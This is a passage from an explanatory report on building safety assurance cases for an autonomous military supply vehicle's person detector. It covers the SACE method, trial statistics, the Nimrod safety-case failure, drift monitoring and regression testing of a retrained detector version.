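A companion method, SACE, covers the machine around the learned component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight stages. The team defines where the machine will operate, identifies dangerous scenarios, decides how the machine should behave in them, and writes safety requirements. It then checks the design, looks for failures the design introduces, plans for operation outside the approved conditions, and verifies the result.

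The seventh stage is the most useful for the supply vehicle, which has to stop and alert its unit in fog. Under SACE, the team must show that the vehicle recognizes when it is leaving its envelope, that it stays safe while crossing the boundary, and that its behavior outside the envelope keeps the risk acceptable. Stopping may not keep the risk acceptable if the vehicle blocks a track that trucks are using.

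The team can describe the operating conditions in too little detail or too much. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus whose designers list "people" without separating children from adults. The supply vehicle's team should likewise separate upright people from people lying down. Too much detail creates too many combinations to analyze.

In the verification stage, which the July 2026 version revised, testers have to justify their choice of test cases. They consider the safety requirements, the features of the environment and their combinations, and rare but dangerous events. SACE covers only work done before deployment, and like AMLAS it assumes that someone else has defined "sufficiently safe".

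### A fragment for the supply vehicle

Suppose the vehicle runs version 7 of its software. The claim is that version 7 fails to stop in fewer than 1% of encounters with a person inside the agreed operating envelope. The team has four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector scores on the independent test set | The detector finds 95% of people in single frames but only 75% at dusk | The images resemble the places of use | Much lower scores on images from another base |
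| Scenario search in simulation | The team has looked for the worst situations and dealt with those it found | The simulator reproduces grass, light and dirt well enough | A range failure that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| 299 range trials without a failure | The failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence | The trials contain the same mix of conditions as real use | Users who meet far more people lying in grass |
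| Tests of the radar-based run-time monitor | The vehicle brakes for some people whom the detector misses | Radar and camera fail for different reasons | Long grass that hides a person from both |

Only the range trials measure encounters, so the 1% figure depends on them. If testers left the monitor on during the trials, the result already includes its effect, and the team cannot count it again to claim a rate below 1%. The team should also check the logs for how often the monitor had to brake. If it had to in 12 of the 299 trials, the detector and planner failed on their own about 4% of the time.

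The weakest part of the case is the assumption about the mix of conditions. Five terrains, two kinds of light and four postures make 40 combinations, so an even mix gives each one seven or eight trials. Even with no failures, those trials rule out only failure rates above about a third. The rest of the evidence is little help for a person lying in long grass at dusk, because the detector is weak at dusk, the simulated grass may be unrealistic, and the radar may also miss the person.

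Encounters with soldiers lying in the grass at dusk make up 2.5% of the even mix. If version 7 fails in 20% of them and in 0.2% of all others, it meets its requirement on that mix, but the claim that it does so is false for any unit where these encounters make up more than about 4%. The team would need more trials to measure the failure rate in these encounters, but it can ask the unit how often they occur.

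### The Nimrod criticism

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, a writer's tendency to look for evidence that supports their argument, among the published criticisms of the assurance case method. The British safety case standard already has provisions meant to counter this bias. Other critics say the method offers too little guidance on building a good argument and handles uncertainty poorly.

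The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009. The defense company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

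Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a suitable assessment would have identified risks from modifications to the aircraft, including the one for air-to-air refueling, and the consultancy fees for one part of the work were over £3 million.

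The supply vehicle's team could make a similar mistake by assuming the vehicle is safe after 299 clean trials. It would then treat the remaining doubts as paperwork and assume the vehicle is still safe with a retrained detector.

The Nimrod affair is stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, and according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, his principles included keeping them succinct, proportionate and "home-grown". In a statement that December, also titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

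### Independent review and recorded doubts

Having outsiders review the case is one response to the criticism, but formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defense technology company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*. Reviewers of the supply vehicle's case should also have the raw trial data, their own test images, enough time, and the authority to refuse to sign.

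Another reply is to make authors identify "defeaters", facts or doubts that would undermine a claim, and answer each one, as the Department of Defense tells them to. Suppose someone points out that the range dummies have steel frames, which radar detects more easily than a human body. The team records the doubt and repeats the monitor tests with dummies that reflect radar as people do. Until the team has those results, the entry stays open and the official who signs can see it.

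Authors may still choose doubts they can easily answer. A program could reduce this problem by asking the operational testers and a few soldiers to list their own doubts before they read the case. That would take a few days, and the soldiers might well include the grass among their doubts.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* reports insights from practitioners and safety experts about their experience of the method, but this doesn't show whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same test reports, with the same hidden flaw, and give one group an assurance case as well. Researchers would then compare how many reviewers in each group found the flaw.

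### The fielding decision

The official can field the vehicle as proposed, field it with a narrower operating envelope, or return it for more work. Tate argues that decision-makers need to understand what limits on location, weather and other conditions the system requires, so a recommendation to approve or reject is not enough on its own.

A narrower envelope can remove the weakest part of a case, but it also removes some of the evidence. If the official excludes long grass, the vehicle is probably safer, but about 60 of the 299 trials no longer apply. The other 239 support a limit of about 1.25%, so testers need 60 more clean trials on the remaining terrains to get back to 1%. Excluding dusk as well would leave about 120 trials and a limit of about 2.5%.

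A restriction also needs something to enforce it. Engineers could store a map of forbidden areas in the vehicle and add a light sensor that stops it at dusk. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, describes a car that returns control to its driver in poor light. The supply vehicle has no driver, so it might stop halfway to a platoon that needs ammunition, and units would have to plan their runs around sunset. An instruction in the manual would be cheaper, but tired soldiers may ignore it, and MIL-STD-882E ranks such procedures among the weakest ways to control a risk.

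Returning the vehicle makes sense if engineers know what is wrong and can fix it, or if the restrictions would leave the unit with little it could use. The benefit has to justify making soldiers wait longer.

If the official approves the vehicle, someone has to accept the remaining risk in writing, at a level of seniority that depends on the hazard's rating. The Department of Defense recommends documenting the tolerable risk and the acceptable range of behavior before deployment. For the supply vehicle without long grass, a one-page statement might read as follows:

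- Hazard: the vehicle hits a person whom it failed to detect, possibly killing them.
- Approved use: software version 7, on gravel, short grass, woodland tracks and sand, in daylight and at dusk, at up to five meters a second.
- Evidence: 299 clean trials on those terrains, which support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.
- What the limit would mean: if 20 vehicles each have 1,000 encounters, up to 200 failures to stop. If people jump clear in eight cases out of ten, the vehicles hit 40 people.
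- Open doubts: people lying down at dusk, and radar tests with steel-framed dummies.
- Conditions: monthly checks, and withdrawal if misses exceed a stated number.

The fourth entry may be the most important, because an official who would readily sign off on "below 1%" might hesitate over 40 people, even though the real rate could be far lower than the limit. That hesitation is useful because it may lead the program to reduce the speed or demand a stricter limit before anyone gets hurt.

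### Detecting drift

Approval applies to the conditions at the time, and those can change. Many serious failures are so rare that they may appear only after fielding, so the Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to need testing in service. It suggests data logging, user feedback, and red teams that try to make fielded systems fail. These measures cost money, can disrupt operations, and create recordings that the program has to protect, since an enemy who obtained the supply vehicle's images, for example, would learn its routes.

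Engineers can look for drift in the camera's images. They measure features of the training images, such as brightness, color or the network's internal responses, and record the normal range. Software then compares each week's images with that range and raises an alert if they differ too much. This is quick, but it measures changes in the images rather than the detector's accuracy. Snow will set off an alert even if the detector still works well in it. A new camouflage pattern may hide soldiers from the detector without changing the average image enough to raise an alert.

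Checking performance directly is slower. Suppose a unit drives the vehicle at dummies 20 times a month, and the vehicle's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a month is about one in three. Checking single images is more sensitive. If reviewers label 500 recorded images of people each month and recall falls from 95% to 90%, they should see about 50 misses instead of 25.

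Because the detector cannot flag its own misses, the vehicle has to save images at random times and whenever the radar monitor brakes without a report from the detector. Each time this happens, either the stop was unnecessary or the detector missed a person.

### What triggers a retest

The Department of Defense requires program managers, in Manual 5000.101, to set criteria for when a fielded system needs new operational or live fire tests. The manual mentions new sensors, new data and new data feeds, but sets no thresholds. For the supply vehicle, a program might choose these:

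| Change | Reasonable minimum response |
|---|---|
| New crate-counting software | Short functional test, if the code is separate from the driving software |
| New camera | New image tests, timing checks and range trials |
| Retrained detector | All image tests, the simulation search, and some range trials |
| Move to a snowy region | Keep the vehicle parked until it has passed trials in snow |
| New enemy decoys or jammers | New attack tests on the complete vehicle |
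| Twice the usual number of misses in a month | Restrict use and investigate |

Keeping safety-critical code separate from other code lets testers use shorter tests for minor updates, as the department's guidebook recommends. They should still check that the separation works, because if the crate counter shares a computer with the detector, it could slow the detector and lengthen the stopping distance.

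Small changes can also add up. If a contractor retrains the detector ten times and compares each version only with the one before, each change may look harmless even though the tenth version differs greatly from the one soldiers tested. The contractor should compare each new version with the last one that went through the full set of tests.

### Regression testing a retrained detector

Suppose the contractor retrains the detector on winter images and delivers version 8. The camera, planner, brakes and computer stay the same. Testers first run both versions on the independent test set, a step they can automate. Version 7 missed 25 of the 500 people, 15 of them at dusk. Version 8 missed 20, but 18 of those were at dusk, so recall at dusk fell from 75% to 70%. Three more misses among 60 images could be chance, so the testers need more dusk images before they accept or reject the new version.

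They then repeat the simulated scenarios that were difficult for version 7. They also search for new ones, because version 8 may have different weaknesses. The earlier tests of the radar monitor may not cover the situations where version 8 needs it, because they used situations where version 7 failed.

### How many of the 299 trials still count

None of the 299 trials tested version 8, but they are still good evidence about the planner and brakes, which stopped the vehicle every time. However, 299 stops without a failure support only an upper limit of 1% on braking failures. That is the whole allowance, so none is left for people the new detector misses.

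Testers can reuse more of the old evidence by playing the recorded camera images through version 8. Until version 7 triggered a stop, version 8 would have had the same view, unless it would have braked or turned earlier for something else. If version 8 detects the person at the same distance or farther away, the vehicle would have begun braking at least as early. If it detects the person later, the recording cannot show when it would have begun braking, because the later images come from a vehicle that was already slowing down.

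Suppose version 8 reports the person at least as early in 260 of the recordings and later in the other 39. The testers repeat those 39 setups on the range, which takes about ten hours instead of the 75 for a full set. If every repeat is clean, they can count all 299 setups toward the 1% claim for version 8 on the original terrains, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The contractor did not train version 8 on recordings of these trials. If it did, the replays are no longer new cases, and none of the 260 counts.
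- Version 8 runs as fast as version 7 on the vehicle's computer, and nobody has changed the camera, brakes or load.
- The planner keeps braking once it has started. A replay cannot show whether version 8 would have lost sight of the person during its own, earlier stop.
- The recordings contain every frame at full quality.

The testers can check the replay method by repeating 30 of the 260 setups live, chosen at random. If all 30 are clean, the replays are probably wrong in fewer than one case in ten. That is reassuring but not precise enough to establish a 1% limit by itself, so a cautious program would repeat more setups live.

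Without recordings, the army could use a Bayesian calculation that gives the old trials half weight, and would then need 149 new clean trials. The half weight would be a judgment, and a generous one if retraining had changed the detector a lot. A version that fails in 1% of encounters would have a 22% chance of passing 149 trials, compared with 5% for the full 299.

The old trials provide no evidence of how the vehicle performs in snow, because none of them took place there. If the army wants a separate 1% limit for snow, it needs 299 clean trials in snow, and the assurance case needs a revised description of where the vehicle operates.

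Some of the extra evidence can come from vehicles already in use. In a shadow deployment, version 7 keeps driving while version 8 processes the same images without controlling the vehicle. If 20 vehicles each meet five people a day, they collect 299 encounters in three days. Reviewers still have to confirm where the people were, and the results have the same limits as those from the replays.

The program should keep version 7 available after version 8 is fielded. The Department of Defense requires test organizations to support monitoring of fielded systems, including the ability to return to an earlier version if problems appear. If nothing else on the vehicle had changed, the evidence for version 7 would still apply, and the army could go back to it on the original terrains without new trials. That might not help in January, because version 7 has never passed a trial in snow, so the vehicles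 would have to stay parked until the thaw or until engineers had repaired version 8.
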